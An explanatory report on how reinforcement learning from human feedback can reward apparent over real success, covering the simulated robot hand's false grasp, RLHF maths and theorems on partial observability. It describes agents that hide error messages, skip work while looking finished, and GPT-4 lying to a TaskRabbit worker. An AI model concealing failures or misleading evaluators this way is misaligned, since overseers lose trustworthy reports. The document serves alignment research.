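# When AI trained on human ratings learns to look right instead of being right

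## How an AI system is trained on human judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. People compare or rate a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict these judgments, and developers then train the system to behave in ways the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could teach simulated robots and game-playing programs, and developers later applied it to language models.

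The basic weakness of this method is that the evaluator, the person whose judgment supplies the training signal, can only reward what they believe the system did. A system that can make its work look better without making it better can therefore earn more reward by doing so. Three cases illustrate the problem, each with a very different kind of evidence. The first is an anecdote about a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The second is an experiment, which other researchers dispute, in which language models became more convincing without becoming more correct. The third is a thought experiment about the worst case, in which a diamond vault's camera can be fooled. Judging the strength of this evidence requires some knowledge of how the training works.

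### Smiles without happiness

This worry predates the training of AI systems on human ratings. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into far more capable machines as their basic values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked, in a chapter he was drafting, whether such a machine would end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the objection contradictory because it supposes a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. Yudkowsky gave two answers in a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*. First, the training examples contain no molecular smiley faces, so they fit a concept of "smile" that includes such things just as well as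 one that excludes them, and the data don't determine which the machine will learn. Second, even a machine that learned exactly what Hibbard would call a smile would seem to work only as long as pleasing its programmers was its only way of getting smiles. Once it had the power, it would wire people's faces into a permanent smile. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, recounts a similar example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI makes everyone smile by paralysing their facial muscles. Another passage of the book, which appears in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives good service until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job more reliably.

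In all these stories, somebody fixes the goal in advance and then stops checking the machine's behaviour. An obvious remedy is to have people keep judging that behaviour as it changes. Hibbard himself suggested in 2004 that expressions of human agreement should reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes. The systems of 2017 were far too weak to do that, and continued human judgment still had a practical appeal because an evaluator who saw a frozen grin could reject it.

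### Easy to judge, hard to specify

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour from moment to moment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which it is unclear how to write one. A simple formula that roughly captures the intention often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

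The standard illustration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". An evaluator spent less than an hour making about 900 choices between pairs of short video clips. Meanwhile, the policy (the trained system, seen as a rule for choosing actions) gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat. For comparison, the staff spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum of the robot's height, joint effort and backward drift. Hopper learned to flip with this function too, but OpenAI judged the result much less elegant.

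The backflip was a favorable test of the method for two reasons. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so they knew exactly what behavior they wanted. On most of the standard benchmark tasks, the feedback came from contractors who had read a description of one or two sentences and spent three to five seconds on the average comparison. A backflip is also easy to judge by eye, because a second or two of film shows nearly everything that matters, namely whether the robot went over and landed on its foot. The method did worse where success was harder to judge from a clip. With real human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspected this was because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

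### The training loop

The procedure runs as follows.

1. The policy acts in its environment, at first at random, and the software records what happens.
2. The software shows an evaluator two clips from the recording, each one to two seconds long. The evaluator picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that they cannot tell, in which case the software discards the pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices. It assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and training adjusts the numbers until the clips that people preferred tend to have the higher totals.
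4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the reward model's total.
5. The changed policy behaves differently, its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the evaluator judges again.

In the 2017 system, these processes ran at the same time. To make good use of the evaluator's time, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked the evaluator about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This way of choosing pairs hurt performance on some tasks.

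The reward model makes the method practical. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report in *Learning through human feedback* that people had to review only about 0.1% of an agent's behaviour, and the model scored the rest. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks whose true reward the researchers knew and withheld. The drawback is that the policy is trained on the reward model's score, so the evaluator influences the policy only through that score.

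For language models, people compare written answers instead of clips. On the website ChatbotArena, for instance, users type a question, read two models' answers and mark which is better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one of their reward models on preferences of this kind. They describe RLHF as the most popular method of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

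### From choices to numbers

How does a pile of choices become a score? Christiano and colleagues assume that the evaluator's choice depends on the difference in value between the clips, with some randomness. Write V(A) for the reward model's total over clip A, and V(B) for its total over clip B. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

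This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. The right-hand form is a logistic function of the difference between the two values, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result. It gives 50% when the values are equal and approaches 100% as A's value increases relative to the other value.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2.0 and clip B a total of 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula predicts that the evaluator will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. If the evaluator picks A, the penalty is −ln(0.82), about 0.20, and training widens the gap between the two values a little. If the evaluator picks B, the penalty is −ln(0.18), about 1.70, and training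 narrows the gap with four to five times as much force. Over thousands of comparisons, the values settle where they best fit people's choices.

People also make mistakes, so the 2017 system assumed that one answer in ten is a random pick between the two clips. This assumption lowers the prediction in the example from 82% to 79%, and it keeps any prediction from exceeding 95%, however far apart the two clips are. An occasional mistaken click therefore does limited damage.

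The coin-toss correction accounts only for random errors. Suppose B is the better clip, but the camera angle makes A look better, so 82 out of 100 evaluators choose A. Leaving the correction aside, the values that best fit these choices put A ahead by about 1.5, just as they would if A were better. The formula cannot distinguish a preference for a clip that is good from a preference for one that only looks good. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the mistaken value.

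### Three quantities and the gaps between them

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The true objective is what the developers want achieved, for example a correct answer, whether or not anyone can see that it is correct. The human rating is the judgment of an evaluator, usually one person with limited time. The reward model's score is an automatic substitute for that rating, and it is the only one of the three that training optimises directly. Experiments often have to use a more careful human judgment to represent the true objective. For one task, Wen and colleagues treat the answer chosen by three to five people with no time limit as correct. This method does not work where even careful people cannot find out the truth.

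Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward without achieving the true objective. It can happen at either of two places.

| Behaviour | True objective | Human rating | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean backflip | high | high | high |
| An endless rally in Pong | low | low, once someone looks | high |
| A persuasive case for a wrong answer | low | high | high |

In the Pong rally, the agent exploits a gap between the reward model and the human judgments it was trained to predict. When the researchers stopped collecting feedback early in training, the agent went on exploring and reached situations that no evaluator had judged. The reward model had to extrapolate, and as Leike and colleagues explain, its estimates could be too high. One agent learned to bat the ball back and forth indefinitely, neither winning nor losing a point. A person watching would soon see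 that something was wrong, so the remedy is to show the new behaviour to an evaluator, record the unfavourable judgment, and refit the model. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue throughout training.

The gap between the human rating and the true objective is harder to close because here the error is in the evaluator's own judgment. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2017 announcement that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct", and gave the example of the robot hand that only seemed to hold its object. Sometimes evaluators see too little, which theorists call partial observability, and sometimes they have all the information but lack the time or skill to check it. Wen and colleagues list findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. In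 this report, "appearance-over-substance exploit" means behaviour that training favours because evaluators judge it to be better than it is.

Wen and colleagues argue that fooling only the reward model is less harmful than also fooling the human evaluator, since people can refuse an output they recognise as bad but will accept and use one that fools them. This is right, provided that someone looks at the output before it does any harm.

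They also point out that fooling people is harder for a policy to learn. The policy never receives the human rating, so a trick that works on the reward model has to carry over to real people. There is a reason to expect that some tricks will. If evaluators have a weakness for confident rhetoric, they will rate it higher. A reward model that predicts their ratings well will also score it higher, and a policy optimised against that model will drift towards confident rhetoric, which then works on the next human reader. No step in this chain requires the system to intend anything. The chain is only a hypothesis about what training tends to do, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens in practice.

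The same distinction applies to the old debate about machines that produce smiles. A machine that counts a molecular drawing as a smile has learned the human concept wrongly, and a person would correct it on sight. If the machine instead produces perfect smiles on paralysed faces, it has learned the concept correctly, but the goal is wrong because nobody wanted smiles in themselves.

### Human ratings in 2026

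Human ratings are now one training signal among several. Developers can often check code and mathematics automatically, for instance by running a program against tests. In AI feedback, another model judges the output, commonly against written principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirms that the company still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It describes the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Its account of the training process does not specify the share of human ratings.

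OpenAI's September *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra credits improvements in alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning" but does not specify whether people or models do the grading. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists conversations from products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data from earlier GPT models, and material that vendors and experienced professionals created for training.

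Changing the judge changes which of a policy's mistakes can be rewarded. Confident prose doesn't affect the results of a test suite, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an input that the tests leave out. A model that grades answers also misses some mistakes, and if it was trained on human preferences, it may miss some of the same ones that people do.

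## The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp

The robot hand is probably the most retold example of a system that won approval by looking successful, but the original account is just three sentences and a short animation under the heading "Challenges" in OpenAI's 2017 announcement, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, and they report that this "addressed this particular problem".

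### Gaps in the record

Amodei, Christiano and Ray do not say how many times they trained the hand, how many of those runs ended in a false grasp, or how many evaluators mistook it for a real one. They also do not say whether the evaluators were contractors or the researchers themselves, or how the hand performed after the lines were added. It may have learned to pick up the object, or evaluators may only have stopped approving the false grasp. The announcement refers to "some domains" in which policies can trick evaluators, but the hand is its only example.

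Christiano and colleagues do not mention the case in either the conference version of the accompanying paper or the longer version with appendices. None of their eight simulated robotics tasks involves grasping. The closest is Reacher, in which a robot arm has to bring a green dot near a red one. The hand is therefore an anecdote, though a credible one, because the people who ran the experiment reported a flaw in their own method and published the footage. It shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

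The appendices do show that the team had thought about what evaluators can see. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because torque doesn't show on video. They told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip, and to click "can't tell" if a clip was hard to evaluate. In the pendulum task, where the pendulum often went off the side of the screen, contractors were to prefer a clip with a visible pendulum that had not fallen to one in which they couldn't see the pendulum.

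These rules work when the evaluator notices that something is missing, such as a pendulum that has left the screen. Someone looking at the false grasp sees a hand and an object in the right places. Nothing suggests that the picture doesn't show whether the hand is holding the object, so they have no reason to click "can't tell".

### How training arrives at a false grasp

Every point on a straight line from the camera's lens through the object appears at the same spot in the picture, so a hand halfway along that line can cover the object just as a hand wrapped around it would. The nearer hand looks bigger, but in a bare simulated scene there is little to compare it with. The white lines presumably helped by providing a reference.

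At the start of training the hand moves at random, and in a few clips it happens to pass between the camera and the object. Evaluators pick these clips over ones of the hand waving in empty space. The reward model learns to give higher scores to positions between the camera and the object, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes those positions more common in the next batch of clips. Evaluators are then comparing hands that are all roughly in front of the object, and they favour whichever looks most like a firm grip. The hand looks more convincing with each round, and this doesn't require it to have a plan or any notion that someone is watching.

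The policy may not have had access to the camera's picture. In the paper's robotics tasks, the reward model uses numerical features such as positions and velocities, and only the human needs the video. If OpenAI set up the hand in the same way, the reward model had enough information to distinguish a hand at the object from one between the object and the camera. It scored both highly because people had approved of both. The camera angle affected training only by influencing people's choices.

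This is also why continued feedback, the remedy for the endless rally in Pong, would not have been enough. Each new judgment from the same angle would repeat the mistake. The 2017 system also favored pairs on which its reward models' predictions differed, which could have made matters worse. Once all the models had learned from the same mistaken choices to score the pose highly, their predictions would be similar, and people would review the pose less often.

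A real grasp would have earned at least as much approval as the false one. One likely reason training settled on the false grasp is that a learner is far more likely to stumble on it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a randomly moving hand has a one in ten chance of lining up with the object horizontally and the same chance vertically, and that it is in front of the object half the time. It would produce a false grasp once in 200 tries. A real grasp also requires the right depth (one in ten again) and the fingers closing at the right moment (say one in ten), so it would happen once in 10,000 tries. Evaluators would therefore see about fifty false grasps for every real one.

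After that, training no longer pushes the policy toward a real grasp. If the two kinds of grasp look the same, evaluators have no reason to prefer the real one, and the reward model learns no difference between them. The false grasp might even look more reliable on video, because a real attempt can visibly fail when the fingers knock the object away, and a hand that stays well in front of the object avoids that risk. Requiring the hand to lift the object would have exposed the false grasp, since the object would not have moved.

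An AI can also learn an easier alternative to the intended task when a programmer writes the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and placing it is fairly difficult, so the arm flipped it over instead, which also raised the bottom face. Anyone watching could have seen that the blocks weren't stacked, whereas the people watching the simulated hand mistakenly thought it was grasping.

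Krakovna and colleagues warn that better learning algorithms may find intricate loopholes that poorer ones miss. The false grasp points to a different problem, since it took hardly any skill. A stronger learner might have reached the real grasp sooner, or it might have found a more elaborate false one that fooled the raters even with the white lines in place.

Software that judges camera images, such as a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures), would also have to guess at depth if it had the same single view as the human evaluator. If it consistently guesses wrong, training will reinforce the same pose. A second camera or a touch sensor would help both human and software evaluators.

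Automatic judges of images can also be fooled. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, describes CycleGAN, an image-translation system that other researchers had trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. One network checked that the maps looked like maps, and the system also had to be able to recover the original photograph from the map. It did both by hiding the photograph's details in the map as a nearly invisible pattern. Black dots on a white roof, for example, reappeared in the reconstructed photograph although the map showed plain grey there. This case involved no robot and no human ratings, so it is only loosely similar to the false grasp. But the map passed inspection, by the network and by eye, even though the system had not learned the translation its designers wanted.

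### Defining the exploit

An appearance-over-substance exploit is behaviour that meets three conditions:

1. Evaluators, going by what they can see and know, rate the behaviour higher than it deserves by the true objective.
2. Training makes the behaviour more frequent.
3. The overrating is the reason. If the evaluators had judged accurately, training would not have favoured the behaviour.

The false grasp fits the definition, which does not require the system to intend anything or to know that an evaluator exists. The evidence that overrating caused the false grasp comes from the fix. The researchers describe the white lines purely as an aid to the evaluators' depth perception, and they report that the lines solved the problem. Without before-and-after figures, this evidence is suggestive at best.

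An isolated rating error doesn't meet the definition of an exploit. Suppose the hand reaches for the object and misses, and a hurried evaluator takes the miss for a success. One wrong rating among hundreds will hardly change the policy. The error becomes an exploit only if evaluators misread such clips often enough for training to produce more of them.

The Pong rally is reward hacking but not an exploit in this sense, because no person would have mistaken it for good play. Krakovna and colleagues likewise distinguish errors from human feedback from those caused by the reward model generalising poorly.

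Tampering with the camera fits the definition if ratings reinforced it. A robot that turns the camera towards a convincing picture misleads the evaluator about what happened, just as the hand did by moving into the line of sight. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for interference with the objective itself. In their extreme example, an AI system hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. This falls outside the definition because the reward no longer depends on anyone's judgment, so nobody is misled.

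Their milder example is harder to classify. A traffic management system might nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach, and the users might then be satisfied with the service. Their high ratings would be accurate by their current wishes but too high by the wishes they had before the nudging. Whether this is an exploit depends on which wishes the developers meant to serve, which can't be determined from the definition.

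A deliberate lie counts as this kind of exploit if ratings taught the system to tell it. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, recount a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It falsely told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment. The lie worked, but the worker was not there to rate GPT-4's behaviour for training, so nothing in the account makes it an exploit of this kind. A model that reports running tests it never ran, because raters have tended to reward such reports, would qualify, whether or not anything in the model represents the report as false.

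The last case is an answer that is both polished and correct. Raters are right to accept it, so it isn't an exploit, even if the neat layout helped persuade them. But a policy that learns to write in a confident, tidy style may also use that style when it is wrong, and a wrong answer that raters accept for its style is an exploit. To detect these exploits, an experiment has to check which accepted answers were wrong, as well as measure how persuasive the model has become.

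### What the retellings added

Later writers have generally told the story of the hand more confidently than the original account supports. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator", and they credit the animation to the paper, which does not report the case. Park and colleagues also cite the paper and add that the hand had "never actually touched the ball". That may well be true, but OpenAI doesn't state in its account whether the hand ever touched it during training.

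Dharna and colleagues present the case as evidence that optimisation can "deceptively shape what that person sees". They also state that the agent never learned the fine motor skills needed to handle objects, which is a reasonable inference about the policy in the animation but goes beyond what OpenAI reported. They asked researchers for first-hand accounts and describe 16 of their 26 anecdotes as new, but for the hand they list only the 2017 announcement, with no additional testimony nine years later.

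Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the most restrained account in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, writing that "evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a robot hand in simulation". Despite the paper's title, they attribute the error to the evaluators' reading of the picture, which is consistent with the record.

Whether the hand "learned to deceive" depends partly on what "deceive" means. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and they state that the system need not have beliefs or goals. They acknowledge that the AI was not explicitly aware of the human evaluator, and attribute the result to how its training was structured. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. A harmless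 hoverfly with a wasp's stripes misleads birds without planning to, and the false grasp can be deceptive in roughly that way.

Lang and colleagues note that other researchers define deception as intentional. Showing that kind of deception would require evidence that the policy represented what the evaluator believed and chose its pose to affect that belief. OpenAI reported no such evidence. The policy probably received only positions and velocities, in which case it had no information about an evaluator. Most readers will take "learned to deceive" in the intentional sense, so it is safer to write that training produced a pose that evaluators mistook for a grasp.

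## What ratings reward when the evaluator sees only part of the outcome

The false grasp depended on a camera angle, but evaluators can miss part of the outcome in other settings too. Someone who asks ChatGPT about recent news can give the answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the model read. Lang and colleagues modeled this condition, called partial observability, mathematically to find out what RLHF rewards when evaluators have to infer what they can't see. They proved theorems about a simplified evaluator and ran small simulations of it. The results show what follows from the model's assumptions, but not how often training fools real raters.

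### From what happened to what the evaluator believes

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a state sequence, s, is everything that happens in one attempt at a task. Each state has a true reward, and the rewards along a sequence add up to its return, G(s). The true objective is a policy's true value, J, which is the average return of the sequences the policy produces.

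The policy has access to the full state. The evaluator gets only an observation, O(s), such as a video or a log file, and two different sequences can produce the same one. From an observation o the evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might lie behind it. The evaluator then judges the observation by the average return under that belief. This is the observed return:

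G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible sequences s′

The evaluator chooses between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with observed returns as the values. The standard RLHF algorithm treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs (up to a constant that makes no difference) and trains the policy to maximise J_obs, the average observed return, which measures how good the behaviour looks to someone with the evaluator's view and beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that the same holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

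The robot hand fits this model. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. A real grasp and a hand hovering in front of the object produce the same picture, and suppose evaluators who see it are 90% sure it shows a grasp. Both cases have an observed return of 0.9. The white lines changed the observation function O so that the two cases no longer looked alike. An evaluator who could tell them apart would give the real grasp 1 and the false one 0, even if the robot, the task and what people wanted all stayed the same.

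Faking a grasp has a higher observed value than attempting a real one only if real attempts sometimes fail visibly. If real attempts succeed 80% of the time, the policy that makes them has a true value of 0.8 and an observed value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while the policy that fakes the grasp has a true value of 0 and an observed value of 0.9.

### Overestimation and underestimation

Lang and colleagues separate the evaluator's errors by direction. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which its observed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its observed return falls below its true return, or zero if it doesn't. E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these two errors over the sequences a policy produces. The false grasp has an E⁺ of 0.9 and an E⁻ of 0. The honest policy has an E⁺ of 0 and an E⁻ of 0.08, because evaluators are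 a little too doubtful about its successes.

Two kinds of fault follow, both relative to a reference policy, which is normally the best policy by the true objective:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if both its E⁺ and its observed value are higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if both its E⁻ and its true value are lower than the reference policy's.

Deceptive inflation, as defined here, does not require intent. Overjustification is meant to describe the waste involved in proving that one has done good work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going over last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the student and adviser have no time left to plan the next steps.

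The paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given state always produces the same observation. The theorem compares a policy that is optimal only by observed value with one that is optimal only by true value. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof rests on one identity, which holds for every policy:

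J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The left side is the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is. The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so its gap must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because the policy's observed value is also higher, and a lower E⁻ meets the definition of overjustification, because its true value is also lower. In the grasping example, the gap is −0.08 for the truly best policy and 0.9 for the policy RLHF selects.

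This is close to simple arithmetic, so it applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, even if training never reaches an optimum. However, the theorem can't be used to predict whether such a pair exists in a given task. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a quantitative version, in which the gap must grow by at least as much as the true value the policy gives up. In the grasping example, the gap grows by 0.98 and the true value falls by 0.8.

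A policy can be good even when evaluators misjudge its actions. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which RLHF picks the best available action even though evaluators overrate it. In another of their cases, RLHF picks an inferior action that evaluators underrate.

### When hiding a failure pays

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software on someone's computer. It first installs a graphics driver, which always works, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The agent can add a short instruction to its command to suppress error messages, in which case the log still shows a successful installation but has no trace of a failed one.

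The driver alone is worth 1 point, and the driver with a working CUDA is worth 11. A visible failure brings the total to −4, and a hidden one brings it to −5 because the user also objects to the hiding. If the log contains nothing after the driver, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The evaluator would then value the outcome at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

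| After installing the driver | True value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an overestimation error of 1.5.

The agent learns to hide failures as long as a silent log gets a higher score than a visible failure. If the evaluator thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability p, the log's expected score is 1 − 6p, which is above the −4 for a visible failure whenever p is below 5/6, or about 83%. Even an evaluator who thinks that three in four silent logs conceal a failure would therefore train the agent to conceal failures. The general threshold is 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding, so raising that penalty from 1 point to 5 lowers the threshold to 50%. The installation's chance of success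 doesn't affect the threshold. In simulations, Lang and colleagues found that the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

More suspicion can also teach the agent the wrong policy. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for 1 point, since an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion values a silent log at −4.4, lower than even a visible failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator rates either visible result above a silent log. Lowering the suspicion doesn't teach the agent to stop either. An attempt with errors hidden produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success, so the evaluator rates it higher on average than stopping at any level of suspicion.

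### When trust is misplaced in either direction

In the companion example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the ordinary installation prints a message only if it fails. The agent can also request a detailed log, which proves success but annoys the user. With a visible failure set at 0 points, stopping after Python is worth 1, success with the detailed log 5, and success without it 6. When the log has no message about NumPy, the agent could have installed it successfully or never tried.

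With a 50% chance of success, the values depend on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that a silent log means a quiet success:

| After installing Python | True value | Observed value at 10% trust | Observed value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Install quietly | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A distrustful evaluator trains the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants. This behaviour, called overjustification, carries a half-point penalty. A trusting evaluator trains the agent to skip NumPy and take credit for work it hasn't done. The agent switches from one behaviour to the other at 30% trust. Quiet installation would be better than either, but it is never rated highest at any level of trust, because skipping NumPy always produces the favourable silent log, while quiet installation produces it only when it succeeds. The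 simulations matched the predicted boundary except in four settings, where the agent kept producing long logs although the formula predicted that it would stop.

Lang and colleagues classify the agent that skips NumPy as showing both overjustification and deceptive inflation. This is correct by their definition, since the agent's underestimation error and true value are both lower than the best policy's. But the agent makes no effort to justify itself. The false grasp also meets the definition without any such effort. The formal term therefore covers more than wasteful displays of good work, and the theorem's "or both" is less informative than it sounds.

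### Correcting for the evaluator's limited view

One possible remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the robot hand as an example. If the model includes the evaluator's mistaken belief that the hovering hand was really grasping, the algorithm can attribute the approval to grasping rather than hovering.

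Theorem 5.2 of the earlier paper shows that even if the algorithm knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons, the feedback determines the return function only up to a constant and a set of possible changes called the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the observation, and im Γ contains every change that could come from assigning different rewards to individual states. A change in both sets would not alter any of the evaluator's choices, so no amount of data can rule it out.

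The CUDA example has this kind of ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 points to a success with errors hidden and subtracting 100 from a success with errors shown leaves the average at 11 and every comparison unchanged. An algorithm with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs could learn these values and train the agent to hide its errors.

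In the NumPy example the ambiguity disappears because the same states recur in different sequences. The evaluator can see how much a failed attempt lowers the value by comparing a failed attempt without Python to doing nothing. Adding that amount back to the value of a visible failure after Python gives the value of stopping after Python, which is 1. An evaluator with 10% trust values a silent log at 1.5. Since 1.5 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6, the algorithm can calculate that a quiet success is worth 6, even though the evaluator never knowingly saw one.

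Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated evaluator and gave the algorithm the evaluator's exact choice probabilities. They ran each setting ten times and got the same policy every time.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing a silent log | Best action | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Install, errors shown | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors hidden |
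| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Stop | Install, errors shown | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that installation succeeded | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that installation succeeded | Install quietly | Install with long log | Install quietly |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, and the belief-aware version succeeded in three. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that one of those successes was luck, because the CUDA task stays ambiguous at a 10% chance of success and the algorithm happened to settle on harmless values. Their theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. They chose the four settings to illustrate failures of ordinary RLHF, so these results don't show how often the correction would help elsewhere.

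Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs can do harm when the feedback remains ambiguous. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among three actions. Two look identical and are equally good, and the third looks different and is better. Ordinary RLHF correctly picks the third. A belief-aware algorithm may instead rate one of the identical-looking actions as terrible and the other as wonderful, which is consistent with all the feedback, and then choose the one it mistakenly rates as wonderful.

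*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) applies the argument to individual training steps: if a supervisor sees the same text whether an answer is grounded or made up, the feedback changes the model the same way in both cases, so the model can't learn the difference from it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related impossibility result for training an AI to report its beliefs honestly.

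### How much depends on knowing the evaluator's beliefs

Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, and beliefs differ between raters. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of error that can be tolerated depends on the task. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator's trust is really 10% but the algorithm assumes 20%. It would infer from the silent log's value of 1.5 that a quiet success is worth 3.5, not 6. This is less than the 5 points for a success with the long log, so the agent would go back to producing long logs. Any assumed trust above 12.5% would cause this.

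Beliefs can also shift with the instructions raters receive. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied raters' beliefs about what an agent is able to do, rather than about what it has just done. They describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who assumes perfect driving will favour the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may go over the edge. In their study with human participants, simple priming about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour people preferred. A belief model for real raters would therefore have to include what they expect of the system and what the developers have told them about it.

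Lang and colleagues also model the evaluator as stateless, with no memory or changing mood, so it is as suspicious of a silent log at the end of training as at the start. Real raters might notice that silent logs were becoming common. Lang and colleagues also consider the extreme case of an evaluator who knows the policy exactly, understands the environment and updates beliefs perfectly. For that evaluator, there is no discrepancy between J_obs and J.

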